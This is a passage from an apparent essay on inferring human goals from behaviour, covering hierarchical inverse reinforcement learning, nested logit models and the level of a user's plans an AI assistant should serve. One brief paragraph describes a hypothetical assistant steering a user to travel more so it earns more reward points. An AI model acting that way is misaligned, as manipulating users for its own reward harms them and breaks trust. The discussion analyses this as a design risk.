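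Real observers also found it easier to infer the destination from human paths. About halfway along, they gave the correct destination an average probability of 73 percent for human paths and 66 percent for those of a reward maximiser. But commitment makes any player's destination easier to infer, so this doesn't show that people commit for that reason.

The idea that people persist for an imagined observer is difficult to test, because someone who persists when alone could always be imagining one. If people want others to be able to tell what they intend, we might expect them to reveal their destination sooner when someone is in the room. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported this in a conference abstract, *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, but their later full paper found no difference. People who shared the map with another player revealed their destination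 later than people playing alone, perhaps because they were waiting to see where the other player was going.

The best explanation of why people persist more when they are with others is therefore that they want to be predictable, but this is less convincing for the 56 percent who persisted alone. Much of their persistence could come from saving effort, or from the reward that Chu and Schulz think people get from having a goal.

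### When persistence costs little

A habit of persisting can still be reasonable if it works well in the situations people usually meet. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, by Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, suggests that this habit makes efficient use of limited mental resources, protects a goal from interference, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward.

Aenugu and O'Doherty tested part of this idea by simulating many versions of the token game, giving the momentum model and the forward-looking model their best possible settings. When the chances of getting each token drifted gradually, the two models did about equally well, even though the momentum model never simulates the future. When the chances suddenly reversed, the momentum model did worse. Their experiments with people had used sudden changes, so they probably make persistence look worse than it is in a world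 that changes slowly.

The neuroscientist's field probably changes slowly most of the time. If a rival project becomes a little more promising each month, she will lose little by using her own recent progress to decide whether to continue. She could lose much more if her funder closed its memory programme overnight, because her sense of progress would still be based on the months before the closure.

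## Does ignoring hierarchy lead to wrong conclusions about what people want?

A commuter takes a taxi to work ten days in a row. A friend would gladly lend him a bicycle, but it has never occurred to him to ask. An observer who wants to know which he would rather use considers two possibilities, that the taxi is better for him by 2 units or that the bicycle is better by 2.

If she uses a flat Boltzmann-rational model with β at 1, she assumes that he compares the taxi and the bicycle every morning. Under that model, he would take the taxi 88 percent of the time if he preferred it and 12 percent if he preferred the bicycle. Each taxi ride therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers the taxi by e², about 7.4, and ten rides multiply them by e²⁰, about 485 million. If she knew that he had never considered the bicycle, she would learn nothing about it from the rides, because he would have taken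 the taxi even if he preferred the bicycle. She would learn only that he prefers taxis to the alternatives he did consider, such as walking.

She doesn't have to be sure of this to avoid the mistake. Suppose she thinks the two preferences equally likely at first, and allows a 10 percent chance that he has never thought of the bicycle and so takes the taxi every day. Ten taxi rides then have a probability of about 35 percent if he would prefer the taxi and 10 percent if he would prefer the bicycle, so the odds that he would prefer the taxi are only 3.5 to 1. The odds stay this low because a person who has never thought of the bicycle takes the taxi all ten times. If he instead had a separate 10 percent chance of overlooking the bicycle each morning, ten rides would give odds of about 2.2 million to 1.

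The example doesn't strictly need levels, since a flat model without the bicycle would also give the right answer. But hierarchy can explain why someone keeps overlooking an option, because a person who plans with a stock of routines compares the same few every day.

### Routines the observer can't see

Cundy and Filan turned this idea into a method for inferring rewards. In their model, a person has a set of options, and each single step counts as a very short option. The person chooses among these options by the Boltzmann formula, allowing for the mistakes they will make later. They can also make mistakes while carrying out an option, but fewer, so a higher β applies there. For example, someone may choose badly between walking and taking a taxi but still be good at walking.

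The observer sees the steps but not the options. When the neuroscientist walks eight steps through the doorway to the coffee machine, she may have chosen each step separately. She may also have chosen "go to the doorway" and then "go to the coffee machine", or taken two single steps before starting the first of these options. If the options follow the path she took, there are five ways to make up each half of the walk and 25 ways to make up the whole. The observer has to add up all of them:

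P(θ | steps) ∝ P(θ) · Σ P(steps | option sequence) · P(option sequence | θ)

Here θ is a possible reward function, and the sum runs over every sequence of options that could have produced the steps.

Cundy and Filan first tried this on simulated taxi drivers, who collected passengers from one of four landmarks on a 5 × 5 grid and took them to another. The observer had to work out which squares, if any, the driver could enter without penalty. The drivers' options were useful but not ideal. For example, a driver who knew the way to his workplace, next to a landmark, might reach the landmark by driving to work and then going one square west. An observer that ignores hierarchy can explain this detour only by inferring that the driver likes something about the route.

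After five trips, an observer who knew the driver's options remained confident in the true reward. The flat observer became more convinced that the true reward was wrong as it saw more trips. In a harder version, the observer didn't know the options and had to consider every set of up to three destinations from a list of 16 squares. The hierarchical method still gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat method gave it less than 0.03.

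The simulated drivers planned exactly as the hierarchical model assumes, so the flat method was almost certain to do worse in this test. The result shows how large the error can get if people plan this way. For evidence about people, Cundy and Filan used Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game assigns the target, so they could check their inferences against the truth, which is rarely possible with human preferences.

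The hierarchical model had options for reaching the pages that players visited most, such as "United States" and "Europe", and it fitted best with about 150 of them. Each model then used a player's first few clicks to pick the real target from a pair of pages that were equally far away, so guessing would be right half the time. The flat model was right 62 percent of the time on average and the hierarchical model 66 percent. An earlier method that used hand-crafted features of the pages did better than both.

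The improvement is modest, and hierarchy may not account for all of it. Popular pages tend to have many links, so a flat model that included a preference for pages with many links might have achieved some of the same improvement.

The method also becomes impractical quickly. If a walk includes five landmarks and the person could have set off for each from any of ten places, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 option sequences to add up. Inferring the options themselves is harder still. On the two-room floor with 19 squares, there are 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) fixed rules for which way to step, and any of them could be an option's policy. Cundy and Filan considered discarding unlikely sequences early, but an observer with a poor model of people might discard the right one.

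### Detours that are part of the job

A detour can also mean that someone has to stop somewhere on the way. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum, 2015) treats subgoals as part of the task itself. In the experiment, 29 people watched workers deliver items in a warehouse. Each job had a destination and one or two hidden lists of items to collect on the way. Participants saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and judged how many lists there were and what was on them.

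Workers could also pick up extra items that were on their way, so passing an item was weak evidence that it was on a list. Going out of the way for it was much stronger evidence. Passing it repeatedly was also stronger evidence than passing it once. If three equally short routes each pass a different item, a worker who needs none of these items will pass item 5 on a third of trips, but on eight trips in a row only once in 6,561 attempts.

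Nakahashi and colleagues' model combined both kinds of evidence, on the assumption that a few lists explained all the paths. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.973 with people's, compared with 0.644 for the best alternative, which interpreted each path separately. In a simulation, after seeing only a few paths, a helper that used the model to guess which item a worker needed did almost as well as one that had been given the lists.

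This is good evidence about how people interpret each other's actions, though it doesn't test how people plan. Participants also knew from the instructions that every job had lists. Cundy and Filan object that this approach requires the modeller to know a lot about the task, whereas a general reward function can describe many kinds of task.

The two approaches give different explanations of why the driver passes his workplace on the way to the landmark. Nakahashi and colleagues would probably treat the workplace as a stop he has to make, while Cundy and Filan could treat the route past it as just the only one he knows. A helper who accepted the first explanation might run the errand at the workplace for him, and one who accepted the second might show him a shorter road. His path alone can't show which explanation is right, but pointing out the shorter road would help, as it did with the fire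 door.

### Keeping track of progress

Another reason engineers look for subgoals is that robots learn faster with them. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method for finding points where the motion changes in the same way across several demonstrations, such as when a parallel-parking driver stops pulling up and starts backing in. The method treats these points as subgoals, adds a record of those already reached to the state, and then applies ordinary IRL.

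This enlarges the state, as in the flat view's remedy, except that the program discovers what to add. With ten subgoals in a fixed order, each state needs only 11 versions, whereas a full record of the past would need one for every possible history.

In a simulated parking task with five demonstrations, a car that learned from these rewards parked successfully 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary IRL. When the car's speed was hidden from the learner, the success rate was 86 percent, compared with less than 10 percent for ordinary IRL. But in a maze with only one route, looking for subgoals made learning 60 percent slower, because it found nothing that the flat method had missed.

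Krishnan and colleagues measured whether the car parked, not whether the inferred rewards match what a driver wants. A reward for reaching a subgoal can help train an agent even if it misdescribes what people want. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, warn that if the reward for completing a stage is too large, an agent may keep repeating that stage instead of moving on. In their method, an engineer specifies the stages of a task, such as finding a key and unlocking a door, and the program infers from demonstrations how much reward to attach to each event.

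Later methods also split demonstrations into subtasks, each with its own simple reward. According to *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025), one such method, which uses deep neural networks to infer both the options and the policy for choosing among them, needs many examples of the task. This is a serious drawback when trying to learn what a person wants from limited observation.

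### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists met a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the choice formula used in IRL is the same as the multinomial logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to infer preferences from choices. The problem arises because the odds between two actions in this formula depend only on the values of those two actions, contrary to Cundy and Filan's passing remark that Boltzmann rationality violates this principle.

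Suppose half the people in a town drive to work and half take a red bus, which suggests that on average they value the two equally. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the town should still drive. But the logit formula treats the car, the red bus and the blue bus as three equally good alternatives, and predicts that a third of the town will take each. An observer who relies on the formula, and sees that half still drive and a quarter take each colour of bus, will conclude that people now prefer driving by ln 2, or about 0.7 units of utility.

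The same mistake grows as a modeller lists alternatives in finer detail. If half the town takes the train and the other half is spread evenly over 20 similar roads, an observer who treats every road as a separate alternative will conclude that people value each road less than the train by ln 20, or about 3 units, only because the roads were listed separately.

The nested logit model deals with this by putting similar alternatives into groups. If V(j) is the value of alternative j, the model first gives each group a score:

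I(group) = ln Σ exp(V(j) / λ)

The sum runs over the members of the group. The model then gives the probability of choosing a group, and of choosing a member within it:

P(group) = exp(λ · I(group)) / Σ exp(λ · I(group′))

P(j | group) = exp(V(j) / λ) / Σ exp(V(i) / λ)

The parameter λ is above 0 and at most 1, and it is smaller when the members of a group are more alike. With λ at 1, the model is the ordinary logit. If the car and both buses have equal values, the predictions are:

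| λ | Car | Each colour of bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 26% |

The group score estimates how good the best member is likely to be. A traveller can therefore decide to go by bus, taking account of how good the buses are, and leave open which one to catch, as in a partial plan. The model also makes choices within a group less random than choices between groups, just as people in Cundy and Filan's model carry out an option more reliably than they choose one.

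But the success of nested logit is not evidence that people choose in stages. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute the apparent randomness in choices to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, such as a sore knee or a heavy bag. Ordinary logit assumes that these unobserved factors affect each alternative independently. A heavy bag affects the red and blue buses equally, so they belong in one group even if the traveller compares all three alternatives at once.

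### Inferring preferences from a whole day

Transport planners apply the same idea to daily schedules. They use travel diaries, in which people record everywhere they go, to model each day as a nested choice. The top level is the pattern of the day, such as going out to work with a stop on the way home. The next level is the times and destinations of each outing, and the lowest is the means of transport. The scores of the lower levels affect the choices above them, so a better bus service can make someone more likely to go out at all.

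Suppose a parent's morning trip to work is worth 5 to her by bus and 4 by car. In the afternoon she collects her child from school, which is worth 6 if she has the car and 2 if she doesn't. A day with the car is worth 10 and a day by bus is worth 7, so she drives. An observer who models each trip separately sees her choose the car every morning and concludes that she likes driving.

The two observers would give a bus company different advice. If the company improves the morning bus by 2, a day by bus is worth 9, and she still drives. But if an after-school club brings the child home, so that her afternoon trip is worth the same as her morning one, a day by bus is worth 10 and a day by car is worth 8, so she takes the bus.

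A flat model could reach the same conclusion if its state included where the car is and whether the child needs collecting, and if it looked ahead to the afternoon. The trip-by-trip model goes wrong because it treats trips that depend on each other as independent. Nesting is a convenient way to represent those dependencies, but the planner has to choose the levels, and badly chosen levels will also distort the results.

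### Letting a language model suggest the possibilities

Cundy and Filan hoped that a good model of human behaviour would narrow down the enormous number of plans an observer has to consider. Language models are an obvious candidate because their training text describes many of the ways people do things. Several recent systems use a language model to propose explanations of someone's behaviour, then weight each explanation by how well it fits that behaviour.

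In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model proposes a few possibilities for each thing the observer can't see, such as a person's goal or beliefs, and Bayesian inference assigns each a probability. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests what an agent might prefer, works out what the agent would probably do in each case, and compares this with what the agent does.

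Such a system could suggest explanations that a modeller might not write down, such as that the commuter has never thought of borrowing a bicycle. But if the right explanation isn't among the suggestions, the system can't select it, however much evidence there is, and will spread its confidence over the wrong ones.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out preferences altogether. It uses a language model to write short computer programs that might produce the observed behaviour, such as one that picks up a toy, puts it on a chair and looks for the next toy. The system gives more weight to programs that match more of the person's steps. Suppose it assumes that people follow their program 90 percent of the time and otherwise pick one of the five other actions at random. If two programs were equally plausible beforehand, then after 20 steps one that matches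 18 is about 91,000 (45³) times as likely as one that matches 15.

To test this, ten volunteers acted out ten scripts on a grid, and another 25 people tried to predict what the volunteers would do next. The system predicted the volunteers' actions about as well as people did. It was better than people at repetitive patterns, but worse at some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The programs also predicted simulated agents' actions well on a new grid.

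These results suggest that an observer can often predict routine behaviour without knowing its purpose. However, the volunteers were following instructions, which favours a method that looks for scripts. A program that puts toys on chairs is also the same whether the person likes a tidy room or was told to do it.

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) infer goals from observed actions using a library that breaks tasks into smaller ones, so that making soup includes chopping an onion. They tested their method on a simulated kitchen with more than 1,000 possible meals, many of which start in the same way. An earlier hierarchical method chose the goal with the shortest plan that fitted the observed actions. The new method also accounts for whether someone with that goal would normally have acted differently.

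Suppose soup can be made in four steps or six, stew takes seven, and a cook's actions fit only the six-step soup recipe and the stew. The earlier method chooses soup because six steps are fewer than seven. The new method may choose stew, because it treats the cook's not using the four-step recipe as evidence against soup.

The table shows how often each method's first choice was the right meal.

| Share of actions seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
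|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Earlier method | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |

The new method was better early on, when a helper most needs a good guess, and worse later. With 80 percent of the actions visible, the right meal was always among its five candidates, so its mistakes at that point came from how it ranked them. Both methods are hierarchical, so the comparison doesn't show what a flat method would have missed.

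Another approach is to record the options so that they aren't hidden. In *SPLASH!* (2025), people demonstrate a long competitive game by choosing manoeuvres from a menu, and the system learns from those choices instead of from the movements. The system needed fewer demonstrations to capture a player's overall strategy. This works if the designer can list the manoeuvres in advance, which is easier for a game than for a career.

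*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) uses one reward for choosing among options and another for the actions within each option. The second reward depends on which option is running, so the same movement can be welcome during one activity and unwelcome during another. In Cundy and Filan's model, the reward for a step doesn't depend on the option it belongs to. If people care about how they carry out each activity, modelling them as hierarchical planners with a flat reward like this will also lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

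### When a flat model does no harm

Flat and hierarchical models sometimes give exactly the same answer. Earlier, a flat observer watched the neuroscientist walk through the doorway and up to the coffee machine, and ended with odds of e², or 7.4 to 1, that she wanted coffee rather than a printout. Suppose she had instead chosen at the doorway between two options, "go to the coffee machine" and "go to the printer". If she wants coffee, the first is worth 16 and the second 14, because she could still walk the two steps from the printer to the coffee. If she wants the printout, the values are reversed. When she chooses the coffee machine, the odds that she wants coffee are again e². Leaving her options out of the model makes no difference here because they follow the best routes.

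Flat models can also predict very well. Rawat and Rust report that one predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes real taxi drivers took in Pittsburgh, on trips set aside for testing. Google Maps used flat IRL on 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. These results would be surprising if ignoring hierarchy always distorted inferences as badly as it did in the simulated taxi world.

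A model can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone turns right at a junction 90 percent of the time and left 10 percent. If we give a right turn a reward of ln 0.9, about −0.11, and a left turn a reward of ln 0.1, about −2.30, the Boltzmann formula with β at 1 reproduces those percentages exactly. As Rawat and Rust point out, setting rewards to the logs of the observed probabilities fits any observed behaviour, much as a utility function over whole histories does. These rewards don't help predict what the person will do if the council closes the road on the right.

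They also show that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour in another, even if the person doesn't plan hierarchically. Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward, but the proof assumes that the observer correctly models how the person plans. Observing ten identical mornings doesn't provide that variety or test the model.

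The restaurant game is a small example with real people. Most players stuck with their first restaurant even when the hidden push had put it two steps further away than the other. A flat observer would conclude that they valued it more by at least two steps' worth of effort, although nothing in the game made it better. This mistake comes from overlooking commitment, so a model with options would make it too if it assumed that players could reconsider at every step.

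Ignoring hierarchy is likely to mislead an observer most when someone repeats a routine that is far from the best available and the observer counts each repetition as a new decision. The error matters more if the observer wants to advise the person, or to predict what they would do with new alternatives, than if the observer only wants to predict what they will do tomorrow in the same situation.

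Hierarchical models can err in the opposite direction. An observer who is willing to assume that people overlook alternatives can dismiss any choice as an oversight. The commuter may have considered the bicycle last winter and decided that he hates cycling in the rain. If so, the flat observer was right about him.

The observer can learn most by telling the traveller that he could borrow the bicycle. If he still takes the taxi the next morning, the odds that he prefers taxis rise by a factor of 7.4. She learns more from that ride than from the first ten combined, if she allows a 10 percent chance that he had never thought of the bicycle. She should probably wait more than one morning, though, because someone who has settled on taxis may not reconsider immediately.

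## Which level of a person's plans should an AI system serve?

An observer who isn't sure why someone takes taxis can wait for more evidence, but an assistant often has to act before it arrives. Suppose the neuroscientist has a meeting with her funder at 9:30 a.m. on Wednesday, in a city two and a half hours away. On Monday evening she tells an AI assistant, "Book me the early train." The assistant can read her email, and before it buys the ticket, the funder moves the meeting to 2:30 p.m.

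An assistant that serves the act she asked for will book the 6:10, while one that serves the plan behind it, getting to the meeting on time, will book the 11:10. An assistant that serves the value behind the plan has more to work out. She is going to the meeting to win a grant, which she wants so that she can find out how memory works. The assistant might book no train because it concludes that she would do more for science by joining the meeting by video and spending the day on her experiments.

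### The case for each level

If the assistant serves the act, she can predict what it will do and check that it has done it. She may also have reasons the assistant can't see, such as breakfast with a former student near the station. But if she has no such reason, an assistant that follows her instruction literally makes her get up at five and arrive almost six hours early. She could try to prevent this with longer instructions. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave AI systems more detailed instructions than they gave human colleagues, because they expected weaker judgement from the AI. But an instruction like "the early train, unless the meeting moves" covers only a change she has thought of.

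Serving the plan lets the assistant replace one means with another, as Bratman's traveller does when he gives up the limo for a cab. Molinaro and colleagues propose that assistants at work should keep an editable map of a person's goals, which links each request to the outcomes it is meant to serve. The map would mark which goals the person has endorsed and which the system has only inferred. They want people to help draw it up, partly because of a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on better-worded goals from an AI. But in another study they cite, people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important.

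The assistant can also serve one plan at the expense of another. If the neuroscientist has to be back for her daughter's concert at six on Wednesday, the 11:10 will get her to the meeting but not home in time. She may also have a plan that she would drop if she reconsidered it. Efficient help then only takes her further along that plan, whether or not she is wrong to persist.

An assistant that looked to her values could notice this and suggest a change, but it would be relying on a less certain guess. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) points out that people form goals from their values, but that those values aren't necessarily obvious from the goals. The neuroscientist might be going to the meeting out of curiosity, ambition or loyalty to the people she employs. If the funder offers her half the money for a duller project that would save everyone's job, whether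 she should accept depends on which of these values matters most to her.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an assistant that maximises what people say they want will reinforce momentary impulses, while one that tries to infer their "true" values may project its own interpretation onto them. It suggests asking people what they mean. For example, someone who says they want to live healthily may care more about enjoying exercise than about improving their blood test results.

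The usual way of training language models makes it hard to separate the levels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train it to produce highly rated ones. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), this technique treats all feedback the same way, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. The neuroscientist might rate a booking highly because she likes short confirmation messages, or because she is relieved that the assistant didn't question her plans.

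In the train case, the assistant can tell her that the meeting has moved and ask whether she still wants the 6:10. Asking matters more at the higher levels of her plans, because the assistant's guesses about them are less certain and more of her life depends on those guesses. If she is asleep and the cheap tickets are about to sell out, it could buy one that she can exchange in the morning.

### A robot that turns on the radio

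The assistant could try to learn her aims by watching her instead of asking. But behaviour may not show which level an aim belongs to, or whether an action reflects an aim at all. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, gives the example of a robot that has to put object A into storage. Object B is in the way, so the upper level of the robot's planner tells a subsystem to grip B. The subsystem turns on the radio, then grips B and moves it aside, and the robot puts A away.

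Armstrong gives two programs that would produce this behaviour. In the mistaken program, the subsystem's only goal is to hold B, and its list of ways to do this wrongly includes turning on the radio, perhaps because the vibrations once shook B loose. In the music-loving program, the subsystem has the goals of holding B and enjoying itself, and it turns on the radio for enjoyment.

An experimenter could tell the programs apart by putting B in the robot's gripper at the start. The mistaken program would then have no reason to turn on the radio, while the music-loving one would turn it on anyway. But someone who has read every line of the music-loving program still has to decide whether the whole robot's goal is storing A, hearing music or some mixture of the two. Armstrong thinks the question has no definite answer as it stands. The subsystem might be like an employee who carries out a manager's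 instructions and whose enjoyment matters, or like an impulse that the rest of a person's mind rejects.

Armstrong thinks the best evidence is how the system treats its own parts. If the robot had a process for reviewing its performance that kept recommending the removal of the enjoyment goal, that would suggest that the robot's only goal is to store A. In contrast, a company that protects its employees' working conditions even when this reduces profits suggests that profit is not its only goal. If a system has no such review process, several answers about its goals may be equally good.

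People review their own habits, and an assistant can use their judgments as evidence of what they want. Suppose the neuroscientist always takes an earlier train than she needs and reads a novel in the station café. She may be bad at estimating journey times, or she may look forward to the novel. If she often complains about wasted mornings, the assistant has reason to suggest a later train, but it should leave the habit alone if she declines.

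### Aims that the top level leaves out

Armstrong's subsystem has an aim that the upper level has no information about. The blog post *Hierarchical planning* suggests that this is normal in human planning, and often useful. It describes "context agents", which plan with many small models of the world, called contexts. Each context is an MDP with its own states and actions, and a reward supplied from outside. When the agent chooses an action in one context, it moves to another context, where that action becomes the goal. "Go to the store" is an action for someone planning how to get groceries, and a goal for someone planning how to travel. The agent repeats this until it reaches a physical movement, then starts again from the top.

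Contexts can lead back to one another instead of forming a strict hierarchy. For example, if a cyclist's light fails on the way to the store, the context for riding a bicycle can lead to "buy batteries", which leads back to "go to the store" with a different reward.

Much of what such an agent cares about is missing from its top-level goal. "Get some groceries" doesn't rule out robbing the neighbours, but the contexts below it limit the agent to options such as going to the shop. An assistant that adopted only the top-level goal and searched for the easiest way to achieve it would lose this restriction. The post applies the same idea to an AI told to do good, which would be safer if it worked through ordinary human contexts, such as choosing a cause and then curing malaria. One commenter thought this was a bit like telling the AI not to think creatively. The post's author replied that the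 agent could still choose "design a new solution" as one of its actions.

Because each context has its own reward, two contexts can favour different choices. Suppose that when the neuroscientist plans her week on Sunday, she wants to be well rested, but when she buys a train ticket, she looks only for the lowest fare. She buys a cheap seat on the 6:10, although on Sunday she would have paid £30 more to sleep longer. An assistant that learned from her purchases would keep booking early trains, while one that learned from her weekly plans would book later ones. The assistant should probably follow the weekly plan if "buy the cheapest ticket" is only a rule that saves her thinking. If she cares about thrift for its own sake, her purchases are evidence of a preference that the plan leaves out.

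In a comment on *Hierarchical planning*, the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan proposed modelling people as hierarchical planners and inferring their goals and subgoals with Bayes' rule. Zhi-Xuan argued that AI systems should represent the tasks and reasons that people themselves treat as means or ends, and connected this to Bratman's work on intentions. The number of possible goals is vast, but people from similar cultures share expectations about what others are likely to want, and seem to narrow down the possibilities fairly easily. Zhi-Xuan expected inference to be harder for both people and machines without these shared expectations.

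The post discusses whether such a model could recognise a player who wants to win a racing game but drives badly. It might, if it had seen the player drive badly while pursuing many different goals. The simplest explanation of a lost race would then be poor driving rather than a wish to lose.

### Instructions about what to do and how to do it

An assistant also has to follow instructions that apply at different levels. "Finish one errand before starting the next" is about which task to choose, while "keep away from the stool when you're carrying eggs" is about how to do a task. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* tests whether separate rewards for these two kinds of decision work better than a single reward for each step.

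The researchers used three simulated environments. In the first, a robot delivered food and medical supplies after a disaster. In the second, a robot carried apples and eggs to a sink. In the third, an agent made a salad. For each environment, a language model turned the written instructions into 24 candidate programs for separate rewards and 24 for a flat reward. All the agents they trained could choose among options. The table shows what share of the agents that completed their task also perfectly followed the instruction about order.

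| Instruction | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all of one kind of supply before the other | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 92.9% |

Thirty people then watched videos of agents from the rescue and salad environments, without knowing how each had been trained. They rated, from 1 to 5, how well each agent followed its instructions. For delivering one kind of supply at a time, agents with separate rewards scored 4.76 on average and agents with a flat reward scored 2.42. For chopping in the right order, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. The two kinds of agent got similar ratings for keeping out of danger zones while carrying supplies, because the state already showed whether the robot was carrying anything.

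The flat reward failed at deliveries because it depended only on the current state and action, and the state didn't record what the robot had delivered last. Defenders of the flat view would suggest adding the last delivery to the state, which should remove this obstacle. The salad task had no such obstacle, and when the researchers wrote the rewards by hand, the flat one did exactly as well as the separate ones. The flat reward was much harder for the language model to write, because the model had to work out from the agent's position which vegetable the agent was chopping. Separate rewards can therefore be useful even when a flat reward could express the same instruction.

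In the stool experiment, the robot was supposed to avoid the stool only when fetching or carrying an egg. It did so with separate rewards, but with the researchers' own flat reward it avoided the stool on every errand.

The ratings probably make all the agents look better than they are, since participants saw only agents that had completed the task. Participants also judged the agents against instructions that the researchers had written, which is easier than judging whether an assistant has understood one's own plans. And an agent could follow the instructions for both levels at once, whereas the assistant booking the train has to choose between the two levels.

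### An agent that starts from values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built an agent that works from the top down. Nobody gives ValuePlanner a task. It receives a set of weights for seven values, including achievement, pleasure and looking after the home, and decides what to do in a simulated household. The researchers adapted the values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The agent tries to maximise:

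total value = Σ (weight of each value × gain in that value)

The sum runs over all seven values and every step. Suppose playing a game adds 5 units to pleasure and cleaning the kitchen adds 8 to looking after the home. An agent with weights of 0.7 for pleasure and 0.3 for the home scores 3.5 for the game and 2.4 for cleaning, so it plays. With the weights reversed, it scores 1.5 for the game and 5.6 for cleaning, so it cleans.

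A language model proposes a list of subgoals, and a second process based on a language model criticises the list for up to four rounds. A conventional planning program then finds the actions for each subgoal or reports that the subgoal is unreachable. After each success, the agent reviews the remaining subgoals and can combine errands.

Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other agents in ten scenarios, made from five sets of weights and two starting conditions. ValuePlanner's average total value was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of the others, and it performed a wider variety of actions. But a language model inferred ValuePlanner's priorities from its behaviour no more accurately than it did the other agents'.

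Most of the advantage seems to come from the criticism, since ValuePlanner scored 12.4 without it, about the same as its rivals. Reviewing the plan after each subgoal didn't raise the score, which was 18.3 without these reviews, though results varied widely between runs.

Language models scored the gains in value, so the researchers checked the scores against human judgements. In one study, 13 people compared pairs of runs, and their judgements correlated strongly with the model's scores. In another, people watched 16 runs and guessed the agent's priorities better than chance. Both studies were small, but they suggest that the scores measured something people could recognise.

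ValuePlanner acted on its own values, so it had no user whose wishes it might override. An assistant for the neuroscientist would have to get the formula's weights from her, and she may not have any. The formula assumes that enough of one value can always make up for a loss of another, for example that enough clean kitchens would compensate for a lost friendship.

### The ideal of a good assistant

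*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption and suggests modelling human decisions in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can in that situation, and then chooses. The weighing is often easy. The paper's example is travel planning, a narrow task for which a single reward can be adequate because people are used to trading time against comfort.

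Weighing can fail when a decision affects more of someone's life. Suppose the neuroscientist has to choose between a larger laboratory abroad and staying near her parents. She may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would settle it, and it doesn't. A utility function has to rank one option above the other or rank them equally, so an assistant that maximised such a function might steer her towards a choice she hasn't made.

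An assistant that works across many parts of someone's life could also gain by influencing how she spends her time. Suppose it gets 10 points for each successful booking and 4 for each useful comment on a draft. If it maximises its total over the year, it has a reason to encourage her to travel more and write less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it a complete ranking of outcomes within each kind of task but no ranking between different schedules of tasks. It would then try to book the best train when she asked for one, but have no preference about whether she asked for a train or for comments. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

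One proposal is that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of the user's utility function. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which is close to Grietzer's idea that AI agents should act from virtues such as honesty and kindness. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is better, lets their values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

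Developers could train for this by collecting judgements about how an ideal assistant would behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something similar, because the people who rate a model's answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than reporting what they would want for themselves.

The right level therefore depends on the system's role. A ticketing service should book the train she names. A good personal assistant would mention that the meeting had moved, but wouldn't cancel the trip on the grounds that this would be better for science. A mentor might reasonably ask whether she needs this grant at all. Harder cases remain open, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. They think society will have to decide collectively what counts as good assistance.

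### Limits on changing what someone wants

An assistant that someone uses every day will also influence what they want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term identity and abstract values. On Wednesday morning the neuroscientist may want to sleep, have the goal of attending the meeting, see herself as someone who turns up in person, and value achievement. They argue that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Rather than choose one, they say the assistant should try to improve its best estimate of her well-being within five limits.

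| Limit | What it requires of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between her layers of preference low |
| Reflective endorsement | Act in ways she will still approve of at the end |
| Bounded influence | Avoid changing her preferences too much or too fast |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that shape what she wants |
| Empowerment | Keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain |

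For inner coherence, they measure how far the layers disagree at each time t, call this D(t), and add it up:

Σ γᵗ · D(t) ≤ ε

Here γ is again the discount rate, and ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. Suppose that before the meeting moved, the probability of choosing the early train was 10 percent based on her wish to sleep and 95 percent based on her goal of attending. A simple measure of the disagreement is the gap of 85 percentage points. After the meeting moved to the afternoon, both layers favoured the later train and the gap almost disappeared.

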